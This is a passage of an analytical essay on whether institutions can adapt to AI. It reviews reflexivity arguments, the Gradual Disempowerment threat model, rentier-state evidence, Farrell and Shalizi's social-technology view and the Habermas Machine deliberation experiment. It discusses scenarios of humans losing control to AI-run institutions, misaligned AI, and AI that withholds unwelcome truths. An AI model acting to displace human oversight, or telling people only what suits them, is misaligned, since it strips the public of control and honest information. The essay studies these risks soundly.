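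Horwitz thinks the question of baselines is somewhat beside the point and objects instead that much of the decline came before AI. In 2020 reporters at the *New York Times* objected to the conduct of James Bennet, who ran the opinion pages, and the publisher gave way and later dismissed him. In Horwitz's view, a newspaper with a working hierarchy would have told the reporters that those pages were not their business. He suspects that AI is speeding up a decline that was already under way. If so, some of what Hartzog and Silbey blame on AI isn't reflexivity.

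Hartzog and Silbey also infer a great deal from design. A tool's design makes some uses easier than others, but it doesn't determine what people will do. In the high-school mathematics trial, a version of the AI tutor that guided students step by step largely removed the harm that unrestricted access had caused. The versions differed in what the designers and the school allowed the tutor to do. Hartzog and Silbey would answer that people in a hurry choose the version that just supplies answers, and they may well be right. But then the danger depends on incentives as well as on the technology, and a school can change incentives by, for example, holding exams without AI.

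One of their own footnotes describes such a response. Lexis and other commercial legal databases offered universities cheap access on condition that law schools train students on their platforms. Law schools noticed that this technology was shaping how they taught, and adapted by building free public collections of legal information.

The critic Gary Marcus, who admires the article, would narrow it in another way. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, he asks for the word "Generative" in the article's title, because the critique concerns current approaches and not every AI that someone might build. "Current" fits better, since the sentencing example could just as easily involve older predictive software.

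Horwitz sees the dispute as one between ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which Perlman favours, and a precautionary approach, which makes sense if the harm would be catastrophic and irreversible. The evidence on skill bears on whether the harm can be reversed. The Norwegian results suggest that trained doctors can stop using the software and work about as well as before. A profession whose juniors never learned the work could not recover so easily, because by then it might have nobody left to teach them.

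### What would show them wrong

Hartzog and Silbey name no finding that would count against their thesis, but some findings would. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same people work with AI for one period and without it for another. The claim about expertise would fail if trials of this kind ran for years and experts kept their unaided skill, and if trainees who learned with AI reached the old standard. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report tentative evidence of the second result. Doctors who had trained with detection software later performed better colonoscopies, though the study covered only six of them and used existing records.

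Ossification needs a different test. Researchers could compare courts, agencies or universities that adopted AI early with similar ones that did not, and count how often each revised its rules. Among the early adopters, they could also count how often staff overruled the software and how often a rule change followed. Counting cases closed or degrees awarded would not be enough, because a court could clear as many cases as ever under rules it could no longer revise. If the early adopters revised their rules as readily as the others, the central prediction would be false, even if some of their staff had become less skilled. If the early adopters had become more rigid, researchers would still have to check whether that trend began before they bought the software.

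The University of Texas law school has already made the kind of change that Hartzog and Silbey fear will become impossible. Bloomberg Law's *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss* (2026) reports the new policy alongside a warning from Julian Nyarko of Stanford that the randomised trials conflict, so the school acted before researchers agreed. Most of the school's teachers learned law before chatbots existed, so a harder test would be whether a faculty that had trained with AI could still notice the loss of skills.

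## The case that AI ends institutions' dependence on people

Hartzog and Silbey fear that institutions will stop working well. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that even if every court and ministry ran superbly on AI, the public might lose the means to make them serve it. Kulveit and five colleagues published the paper in January 2025 and presented a version that July at ICML, a machine-learning conference. In their scenario, companies, officials and households hand over one task after another because AI does it better or more cheaply, and people lose influence as a side effect, without an AI suddenly seizing power.

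### Six claims

The argument runs as follows:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of control weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
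4. Where the systems already reward harmful conduct, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems influence one another, so a failure in one can worsen failures in the others.
6. If the failures grow, especially if they grow together, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

Explicit control is the familiar kind, as when voters remove a mayor or shoppers abandon a bakery. Implicit control works without anybody intending it. A government that lets its schools and hospitals collapse will eventually have fewer skilled workers to tax, recruits who are too ill to serve, and too few clerks who can write a letter, so it has a reason to maintain them even if no voter raises the subject. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit control is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without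 it.

Explicit control also depends on implicit control. An election binds a president partly because a president who ignored the result would need soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate. The third claim therefore covers votes as well as labour.

The fourth claim is that AI lets institutions carry out policies that employees are reluctant to enforce. A company that profits by making subscriptions hard to cancel has had to employ people to obstruct customers. Some of these employees take pity on customers and cancel the subscription, but software can follow the policy every time.

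In the equation given earlier, Hartzog and Silbey question *h*, the probability that institutions keep their adaptive capacity. They do not address *a*, the probability that institutions adapt if they keep that capacity, but Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt it. Past governments made electricity and cars safer for people whose work they needed. A government that no longer needed people's work could notice a harm and judge it correctly, but still have little reason to act.

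### What a state needs people for

The best-known link is taxation, described earlier, which makes a ruler bargain with the people whose work pays for the state.

States also need people to use force on their behalf. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament building, but the officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated surveillance and security forces to weaken this check, because a state could then suppress a revolt without relying on soldiers who might refuse.

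The legal system is a less obvious case. Politicians might rely on AI to recommend laws, draft them and explain existing ones. People would still hold every office and sign every bill. But if the law became too complicated for anyone to follow without AI, citizens and their representatives would find it hard to contest, and the state would have less need of lawyers, clerks and judges who might object.

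### A worked example

AI might make states less dependent on people's work for tax revenue. Suppose a state collects 100 units of revenue, 80 of them from people's work. AI later makes the economy much larger, and the state collects 200 units, only 20 of them from people's work.

In both periods the government could save 10 units a year by closing rural hospitals. Angry citizens would strike, emigrate or hide their income, which would cut the revenue from work by a quarter.

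| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 100 | 200 |
| Revenue from people's work | 80 | 20 |
| Loss if people withhold a quarter of it | 20 | 5 |
| Loss as a share of total revenue | 20% | 2.5% |
| Share they must withhold to cancel a saving of 10 | 12.5% | 50% |

Before AI, closing the hospitals saves 10 units and costs 20, so a government that cares only about money keeps them open. After AI, closing them still saves 10 but costs only 5, so the same government would close them. To make the closures unprofitable, citizens would now have to withhold half of what they pay instead of an eighth, which takes far more organising.

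The result assumes, among other things, that withholding work is the citizens' only means of pressure. If they can vote the government out, ministers have to worry about more than revenue. It also assumes that citizens cannot cut off the remaining 180 units. The Shah of Iran had plenty of oil money in 1978, but strikes by fairly few oil workers cut off much of it and helped to bring him down. The technicians who keep data centres running might have similar power, and so might customers, if AI companies earn their profits by selling to the public. The AI companies could also threaten to withhold the 180 units, which would give them the leverage that citizens had lost.

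Even if all these assumptions hold, the example shows only that citizens can no longer compel the government. The hospitals cost 10 units out of 200 instead of 10 out of 100, so a well-meaning government could more easily afford them.

### Why one institution may not rescue another

When one institution fails, people usually hope others will correct it. If companies stop needing workers, for instance, the state can tax the companies that own the AI and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues use this example to show how a remedy can *shift the burden* from one system to another. Citizens would rely on the state for the money they used to earn, and the state would rely on AI for its revenue. This would solve the economic problem as long as the state kept serving people, but it would also remove one of the state's reasons to serve them. In the worked example, this kind of redistribution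 moves a state from the first column to the second.

They add that influence between systems can help or harm human interests. Money can pay for a campaign to protect jobs or for one to abolish the rules that protect them. In the past, much of this influence reflected human interests because people earned the money, cast the votes and wrote the books. If AI does more of the earning and writing, the influence may reflect something other than human interests.

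The same incentives also act on every system at once. A ministry that might stop companies from replacing their staff is under pressure to cut its own costs, and its country is competing with others. But separate checks are most reassuring when they fail independently. If three checks each had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing, all three would fail once in a thousand cases. If one cause could disable all of them, the figure might be close to one in ten.

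Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the most detailed critique of the paper, raises a good objection. The economy, culture and the state start out serving people fairly well, so their influence on one another might keep them that way. Rich human consumers would pay for culture that suits them, and human voters would protect human property. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that this influence could just as easily work against people. That is true, but it doesn't show which outcome is more likely.

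### Oil money as a test

No state yet gets most of its income from AI, but many have depended on income from oil, which takes few workers to produce. Political scientists call a country with this kind of income a *rentier state*. In theory, its ruler can keep taxes low and buy support with jobs and subsidies, so citizens have less reason to demand a say in government and less to bargain with.

Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as a precedent, and so does *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI. The token tax paper states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman, and the theory doesn't require citizens to be poor. The Saudi government spends heavily on its citizens, but they still can't vote it out.

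In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) challenged the evidence for the theory. Earlier studies had mostly compared countries with oil to countries without it, which differ in many other ways. Bad government could also cause reliance on oil, if badly governed countries develop little else. Haber and Menaldo assembled data going back to 1800 and used methods that in effect compare each country with itself over time. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy.

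Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that this was correct only until the 1970s. Much of the long record is uninformative because no country produced oil before 1860 and only four produced significant amounts as late as 1949. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits. Governments then nationalised their oil industries or forced better terms, and the money began to reach rulers.

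From 1940 to 1980, countries with at least $100 of oil income per person became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, or five times the rate if the threshold for producers is raised to $500 per person. Andersen and Ross also criticized Haber and Menaldo for finding it reassuring that most of 53 resource-reliant states had become more democratic, because countries without oil had moved much further towards democracy.

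Later work mostly supports Andersen and Ross. Ranjit Lall (2017) used a different method for handling gaps in the data and also found a negative effect that appeared only after the nationalisations. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) found that 33 of 36 countries had become more democratic ten years after their oil production peaked. After fifteen years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of nine percentage points relative to the trend elsewhere, and by about twenty points among larger producers. Ross co-wrote both this paper and the earlier one with Andersen, and has long defended the theory, so Lall's result is a useful outside check.

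Norway shows the limits of the theory. It was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, with parliament deciding how much of the oil money the government may spend. Most of the research is about whether dictatorships become democracies, and Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, concludes that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. This is good evidence that independent income helps unaccountable governments stay that way, but much weaker evidence that an established democracy will stop answering to its citizens once it has such income.

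Norway is only a partial test of the hypothesis, though, because Norwegians kept working and paying taxes. Oil states also need human soldiers and officials, so even the worst of them still depend on people in some ways that AI might end.

Oil money began to hold back democracy only when governments gained control of it, and a successful tax on AI would give them a similar source of income. The token-tax paper nevertheless recommends such a tax, partly to prevent disempowerment. Its best point is that legislators should pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. Norway's experience suggests it also helps to decide how the money will be used while the government is still answerable.

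Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, strongly agrees with Kulveit and colleagues but doubts that taxes matter so much. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he recalls the presidential candidate Mitt Romney's remark that 47% of Americans paid no income tax. Those people could still vote. Mowshowitz thinks ordinary people's influence comes more from their ability to rebel and from the need for somebody to do the work. If he is right, the oil evidence tests only a minor part of the hypothesis.

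### Owners, voters and kings

Davidson's main reply is that people would keep their property and their positions of power. They would lose their wages, but some would still own shares and land. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, competition should push their pay down towards the cost of running them, because they are easy to copy, and governments could tax the rest. Davidson can't see how the leaders of America, China and the big AI companies would lose control unless their AI was *misaligned*, meaning that it pursued goals its makers or users did not intend. He guesses that a world where everyone loses power even though AI is aligned is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

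In a comment on Davidson's post, Kulveit replied that property rights depend on a state to enforce them, so people would have to rely more on the state. Davidson asked why, since people's property already depends on the state. One reply on Kulveit's behalf was that a worker robbed of her savings can still earn money, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve.

Kulveit also argued that formal power can become empty. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and its forerunners collected money for the medieval Crown. Kings once had a large say in these taxes and could spend the proceeds, but now they can do neither. A government's AI might likewise serve the state as an organisation while human leaders approved whatever the AI produced. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought a civil war over it and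 was executed. The example shows that a title can outlast the power it used to confer, but it is poor evidence that rulers can lose power before they notice.

Davidson concedes that states may lose their incentive to care for citizens whose labour has no value, and that a few people would probably end up with most of the wealth. Institutions would then still answer to somebody, and might even adapt to AI very skilfully, on behalf of the few hundred people who owned it or held high office. His reply is therefore strongest against the claim that all of humanity loses control. It gives much less reason to think that institutions would go on protecting the public.

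The economist Tyler Cowen is more sceptical. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), he asks when humans were ever in control, and expects AI systems in different countries and companies to check one another instead of colluding against people. Mowshowitz answers that the hypothesis involves no collusion and that competition is enough, because a company or government that insists on human decisions may lose to one that doesn't.

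Davidson also suggests waiting, because a problem that grows slowly is easier to study as it appears, and people will later have better AI to help them solve it. This is the adaptation argument again, and it assumes that institutions will still want to respond. In the most convincing scenario Davidson could imagine where they don't, people who profit from handing over power adopt beliefs that excuse it, and companies stop offering AI that tells customers unwelcome truths. He found this scenario more persuasive than he had expected, but still unlikely.

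### Writing people into the rules

If institutions stop needing people, the law could still require them to use people. Kulveit and colleagues propose mandatory human oversight of important decisions and limits on AI's ownership of assets. Juries show that a rule can give people real power over an institution that could function without them. A judge sitting alone could decide most criminal cases faster, but in many countries a court can't convict someone of a serious crime unless a jury agrees. Juries have sometimes refused to enforce laws they thought unjust.

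Mowshowitz doubts that such rules would last. They would be expensive, and countries without them would have an advantage. People could simply sign decisions that an AI had made. Supervisors would have little reason to object if they didn't understand those decisions and expected to lose their jobs for slowing things down. Jurors are in a stronger position because they can follow most trials, and the court can't dismiss them for acquitting. People overseeing AI would need similar protections to have the same effect.

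Two mathematical models from 2026 reach different conclusions about requiring human participation. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models how people's abilities decline as they rely on AI. In the model, people remain capable until AI capability passes about 0.85 on the model's scale. Beyond that point, their abilities can collapse, leaving them dependent on AI, and recovery is extremely slow. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserves most of their ability in the model.

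Sahoo (2026) is more pessimistic. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* simulates governments that keep spending on visible crises until they have lost the experts who could plan ahead. In the simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years without safeguards. Procedures for contesting AI decisions, along with guaranteed attention to important long-term problems, delay this to 25 to 35 years but don't prevent it. Sahoo therefore recommends stronger measures, such as constitutionally protected budgets for prevention and a rule that people must deliberate over the most important decisions.

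Neither model is evidence of how real institutions behave, because the results follow from the equations the modellers chose. *The enrichment paradox* also claims that ability universally falls once people lose the tool, and cites the decline among the Polish endoscopists, but the Norwegian trial found no lasting decline. A rule that preserves skill also doesn't necessarily preserve influence, since a country could have thousands of capable accountants whom no employer or ministry needed.

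### If AI never replaces everyone

The full hypothesis assumes that AI can do nearly all the work institutions need. Kapoor and Narayanan would expect obstacles outside the technology to prevent this for decades, though AI has already outpaced some of their expectations.

Partial replacement would weaken people's position without destroying it. If the state in the worked example still drew 50 units from people's work, they would have to withhold a fifth of that work to cancel the saving of 10. That is harder than withholding an eighth but much easier than withholding half. The remaining workers might even gain leverage, as the Iranian oil workers did, while those AI had replaced lost theirs.

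People might also lose influence while they still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that workers will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. Suppose such a team wins contracts because it is fast, but its members accept whatever the AI suggests. The work might then reflect human values less than before, even though people still draw salaries and sign the documents. This argument doesn't require AI to replace nearly all workers, but it does assume that people defer to AI on questions where their values matter.

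In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks Kulveit and colleagues treat people as onlookers. In their scenario every feedback loop makes matters worse, whereas past technologies also provoked resistance that changed how societies used them. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines two decades later. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues warn, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions. For example, the EU's tradition of protecting workers might soften the shock, while the Chinese Communist Party could restrict AI for reasons of its own.

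Jedlička is right that the scenario leaves out much of the politics. But he admits that the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect, and the resistance in his modern examples works partly because institutions still depend on people, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to end. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won some limits on AI use because the studios still needed their scripts. Jedlička expects other skilled professionals to be better placed to organise than earlier victims of automation. They would have the most bargaining power if they organised before their employers could manage without them.

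## The case that AI is one more social technology, and can strengthen institutions

Hartzog and Silbey, like Kulveit and colleagues, describe AI as an outside force acting on institutions made of people. Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, reject that division. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat markets, bureaucracies and democracy as social technologies, and AI as the newest one. They accept that AI will change institutions, perhaps a great deal, but see this as another stage of an upheaval that began with the Industrial Revolution. Other writers go further and argue that AI could make institutions better at adapting.

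### What a language model has in common with a market

Farrell and Shalizi start from Herbert Simon, who worked on economics, public administration and early AI. Simon held that people can take in only a small part of a complicated world, so they build arrangements that process some of the information for them. A baker can use the price of flour to decide how much to order without knowing about the drought in one country and the strike in another that affected it. A census or an election result likewise reduces millions of facts or opinions to something a person can use.

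Farrell and Shalizi call such a summary a *coarse-graining*, a representation that keeps some features of a complex thing and drops the rest. A language model is one too, because training compresses an enormous body of text into statistical patterns. With the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans, they had already written in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) that large models do for "written and pictured culture" what markets do for the economy. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, had compared machine learning to bureaucracy, because it classifies people, and to markets, because it allocates things.

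The comparison is also about relations between people. When somebody asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter, the answer draws on letters by thousands of earlier applicants and on the judgements of workers paid to rate the model's output. On this account, the applicant is dealing with all those people through the chatbot, much as someone who buys a shirt is dealing with cotton growers she will never meet. Shalizi (2025) writes that language models are "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

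Every summary leaves something out, and some people gain from the omission. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect each load. This helped trade, but grain elevator owners could mix just enough good grain into poor grain to raise the whole lot to a higher grade. The farmers who had sold them the grain felt robbed, but the trick was so hard to explain that they struggled to organise against it. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar grievances about AI. These may be even harder to explain, because nobody knows exactly what a language model discards.

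Summaries can also change what they describe. *Seeing Like a Data Structure*, an essay published on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, describes how states turned tangled woodland into single-crop plantations so that they could measure their forests.

### Why they expect bureaucracies to keep their people

Some enthusiasts believe that AI could replace most officials. They think a bureaucracy exists to carry out its leaders' orders, which get distorted on the way down, and that AI agents would carry them out exactly. Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier suggested that one vast AI system might complete all of a bureaucracy's tasks, but they also warned that a state run this way could threaten liberty.

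Farrell and Shalizi think ideas of this sort helped inspire DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the American federal government. One of them asked a person close to the project whether firing so many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that this was a non-issue because artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at almost everything, would arrive in 2026, and the government would then have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway.

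Their main objection is that obeying orders is only part of an official's work. Simon and two co-authors described how the Work Projects Administration, an American agency of the 1930s, had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. Software can weigh these goals once somebody has decided how much each matters. It can't determine the right weights, because people disagree about them and no measurement would settle the disagreement. The same choice recurs at lower levels, for instance when a local office must choose between a project that hires many people now and one that builds a useful bridge.

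Lower officials also know things their superiors don't. If orders leave a local office some discretion, the office can adjust them for a flooded town or a closed factory. An AI that removed all the distortion would also remove that discretion.

Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to mix with older institutions in untidy ways rather than replace them. The branches of the American armed forces use such different vocabularies that the Pentagon runs a programme to agree on terms. Language models are very good at this kind of translation. But some differences in wording reflect real differences in how the branches work, and a smooth translation could hide them until an operation goes wrong. Rivalry between branches is also useful. If the Air Force proposes an expensive vanity project, the Navy, which has its own planes, can recognise the waste and has a reason to tell its friends in Congress. Farrell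 and Shalizi don't claim to know how easier coordination would affect this kind of reporting, but they make a "hesitant bet" that leaders will find an AI-assisted bureaucracy harder to control than critics fear and enthusiasts hope.

### Reflexivity before AI

On this account, AI does transform the institutions that are expected to adapt to it, as earlier social technologies did. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell takes up Shalizi's earlier suggestion that the *Singularity*, the sudden break in history that some people expect from AI, has been under way for two centuries. Bureaucracies and large markets displaced older and more intimate ways of organising life. Fast, cheap printing helped cause the French Revolution, which destroyed many of the institutions that might have regulated printers.

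Farrell and colleagues say that social technologies have "markedly different" effects from those of steam or electricity. The argument that institutions will adapt to AI usually relies on the precedents of electricity and cars. If Farrell and colleagues are right, optimists can still argue from precedent, but they should use print, markets and bureaucracy instead.

Those precedents include some successes. Editors, peer review and libel law developed around print, and deposit insurance and the Securities and Exchange Commission around markets. They worked unevenly, needed constant revision, and existed only because people campaigned for them over long periods. For the adaptation argument, electricity and cars are mainly evidence of how well institutions adapt if they keep their capacity (*a* in the earlier equation). Print and markets add some evidence the argument lacked about whether institutions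 keep that capacity (*h*), because they altered the institutions that had to respond to them.

The record of earlier social technologies is weak evidence, because there have been few of them and parts of the record are terrible. In Maoist China, provincial officials exaggerated their harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and over 30 million people starved. The famine shows that a familiar kind of danger can still be enormous. Farrell and Shalizi cite it as a warning about language models that governments train to avoid awkward subjects, since officials who relied on them might not see a disaster forming.

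### Does the argument need AI to stay limited?

In the 2025 article, Farrell and colleagues said that large models were not intelligent agents and would not become agents with more data and computing power. They accepted that someone might build an artificial agent one day, but thought existing attempts were very far from human abilities. That August, in a post excerpted in *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), Farrell agreed that the models had improved but noted that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was talking less about AGI.

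This part of the case is much less convincing now, given AI's recent record in software and mathematics. An organisation can give an AI system a goal and leave it to work, whether or not the system is an agent in the philosophical sense.

In their more careful 2026 essay, Farrell and Shalizi claim that AI can't replace bureaucracy even if it becomes AGI, provided the AGI descends from current technology. Their point about conflicting goals holds however much AI improves. A superb AI could calculate for a wartime minister what each mix of tanks and civilian goods would cost, but somebody would still have to choose. That doesn't show that the choice requires a bureaucracy. A president could set the broad priorities and leave AI agents to negotiate the rest, which would still be a kind of politics, though without officials.

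To rule this out, Farrell and Shalizi must also claim that AI would do officials' work badly. They argue that training favours good average performance, so a model does worse on rare or new cases and may give no sign that its output is unreliable. They quote Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who point out that a human official can use an odd case to rethink the policy, whereas an algorithm applies the categories it already has.

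As a general claim about novelty, this now looks doubtful, because AI has solved famous mathematical problems that were about as novel as a task can be. But mathematicians can check a proof, and nobody has a comparable way to check whether a claimant's unusual circumstances deserve an exception. The limit may well last longest in the work that Farrell and Shalizi care about. That is a prediction about the pace of progress, though, and it doesn't follow from classing AI as a social technology.

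One experiment suggests that market rules still matter when the traders are AI agents. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) describes how agents built on language models traded under different rules. In a call market, where bids and offers all clear together, the agents achieved 88.6% of the possible gains from trade. Where only sellers or only buyers could post prices, they achieved about two-thirds. Changing the rules made about as much difference as switching between very different models.

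So AI agents also need good institutions, as Farrell and Shalizi would expect. But these markets had no human traders. A society in which AI agents traded and governed under well-designed rules would fit the social-technology view, but it would also be what Kulveit and colleagues fear. The view gives a good reason to think institutions will last, and a weaker reason to think they will still need people.

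### Using AI to raise adaptive capacity

In *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders treat AI as a technology that magnifies the power of whoever uses it. The user could be a lobbyist or a dictator, but also a citizens' group with no policy staff or an agency with too few people to read its post. Schneier and Sanders want democracies to favour uses that spread power rather than concentrate it, and to build public AI models as an alternative to private companies' models.

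If AI only magnifies existing power, however, it won't help a regulator catch up with the companies it regulates. A tool that let both sides do three times as much work would leave the company as far ahead as before, or further. The regulator catches up only if it gets better tools than the company, or if the tools help most with the tasks where the regulator was weakest. Schneier and Sanders are therefore describing something governments could do, and their argument, like the normal-technology view, is partly a prescription.

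Richard Susskind wants to redesign institutions instead of giving the existing ones better tools. According to his OECD profile, he advised the Lord Chief Justice of England and Wales on technology from 1998 to 2023. In the American Arbitration Association's *Systems vs. Mindsets*, he complains that most innovation in law merely automates inefficient old processes, and he expects the largest gains to come from systems that prevent disputes. If a landlord keeps a tenant's deposit, a court with good software might hear her case sooner, but she would have been better off if a neutral body had held the money from the start. Susskind cares less about whether AI will replace judges than about whether governments or companies will use it to build alternatives that people trust more than courts. The association has an interest in this idea because it runs an alternative to courts, arbitration.

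Such a system might serve tenants well and still make the law worse at adapting. If private software settled almost every deposit claim, few would reach a judge who might notice that landlords had found a new trick. A public system that published its results would pose less of this risk.

Courts have shown that they can change quickly. When Susskind's book on online courts came out in 2019, remote courts were "just theory", according to The Practice's *What Carries Over?* (2020). Within months the pandemic had made them ordinary. But the courts had little choice, and much of the change was holding the old kind of hearing by video, the sort of innovation Susskind values least. He wrote his doctorate on AI and law in 1986 and promoted the technology for decades, but Legal Talk Network's *Perplexed about AI?* (2025) reports that the speed and direction of recent progress have given him pause,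 and that he now asks readers to imagine a world in which AI sidelines humanity.

### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment in this area, which tested whether AI can help people who disagree find common ground. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. The system used Chinchilla, a language model that was already dated, so the results provide little evidence of what AI can do now, but the experiment's design is still instructive.

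About five people, who never speak to one another, each write a short paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model uses each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system combines these predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election. The participants then rank the best drafts themselves and criticise the winner in private, and the system revises it. A round takes about fifteen minutes.

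To compare the system with people, the researchers randomly chose one member of each of 75 groups to act as mediator, and promised a bonus for every statement that the group liked best. Participants preferred the system's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the system's statements clearer and more informative. Their ratings showed no significant difference in how fairly the statements summed up the group's opinions or in whether they included the minority's view. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show that the system could beat a professional.

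The participants' own opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on either side of a question, and this gap grew by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read one another's opinions did not converge. But groups converged about as much when the human mediator's statement had won, so the effect may be due more to this form of mediation than to AI.

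The statements represented dissenters fairly well. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their views received 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% after the critiques. Opinion still shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements had caused the shifts. However, the assembly left out the expert testimony that usually informs such meetings, and the system couldn't check facts, so it might have repeated a misinformed group's errors in a well-written statement. Of the four parts of adaptive capacity, the experiment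 is mostly relevant to judging a problem and deciding what to do about it.

### From the experiment into politics

Nobody in the experiment had much to lose. The researchers screened the questions to avoid provoking abuse, and no law depended on the answers. But if a town council used the system to decide where to put a waste plant, the council would choose the question and the participants, and could ignore the result. The company building the plant might encourage friendly residents to sign up, and residents might exaggerate their objections to shift the compromise. The system has some protection against exaggeration because it counts rankings, not strength of feeling, but it predicts those rankings from what people write, so exaggeration could still affect the result.

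Larger groups bring other problems. Tessler and colleagues' follow-up paper, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, describes a hypothetical town where 1,000 residents deliberate at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would look for agreement at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, then across the whole town, and residents could inspect the statement at every stage. The paper warns that with very large groups the system might produce bland statements that everybody endorses, and that people would struggle to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions included opinions the AI had made up. It treats the system's statements as proposals that people can reject.

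Governments already face a version of this problem when they consult the public. Farrell and Shalizi cite Daniel Berliner's finding that language models are good at identifying broad patterns in public comments but poor at spotting the rare comment that contains something new. That comment may be the one an agency most needs, such as a nurse's report of a device failing in a way nobody predicted. An agency that read only a model's summaries could process many more comments but miss more of the new information in them.

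People also have to be willing to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which information about AI-assisted deliberation made people less willing to join, especially if they were sceptical of AI. If sceptics don't take part, an assembly stops representing the public, however fair its statements are. People in the study didn't get to try a working system, so a good experience might change some minds.

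Other critics question the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that designing for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, and Oleart and Palomo Hernández's view that technical fixes of this kind take the politics out of politics. A union and an employer, for instance, may gain more from a clear account of their disagreement than from a statement they can both sign. Tessler and colleagues answer that a group statement can record disagreement as well as agreement, but concede that people who never meet may miss the trust and empathy that develop in person. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, similarly argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democracy.

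*Habermolt* (2026) identifies a more basic limit, which is participants' time. An AI mediator can read thousands of opinions, but each participant still has to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would save a lot of time, but citizens who hadn't taken part would learn little from the discussion and might see no reason to accept the outcome. It would also replace their participation with AI, which worries Kulveit and colleagues.

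Governments can use the same tool for opposite purposes. In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell distinguishes reformers who want officials to obey the people at the top from those who want to free officials to respond to obvious needs and to the public. A ministry could use a language model to pass local offices' complaints upwards, or to check that every office is following orders. The people who approve the budget will often prefer the second use. A convincing field trial of AI-assisted deliberation would therefore need to include a question that the sponsoring government would rather avoid, and track what the government did with the answer.

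## Did earlier technologies also change the institutions that governed them?

Electricity, cars, railways, the telegraph and printing all changed the institutions that governed them. AI may still differ from all five, but in narrower ways than critics claim in the simplest form of the reflexivity objection. They argue that electricity and cars changed how people lived and worked, but AI also changes the courts, regulators and newspapers that have to respond to it. Farrell and colleagues draw a similar line between social technologies and inventions such as steam power.

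### Cars and the police

Before cars became common, most Americans had little to do with the police. *The New Public*, by the legal historian Sarah Seo (2016), describes communities that enforced their norms mainly through custom and private lawsuits, while patrolmen bothered drunks, vagrants and prostitutes. Road deaths rose by 500% between 1913 and 1932, and legislatures passed speed limits, licence requirements and detailed rules on matters such as brakes and the angle at which a driver should turn a corner. August Vollmer, the police chief of Berkeley, California, thought few people could drive for an hour without breaking at least one of these laws.

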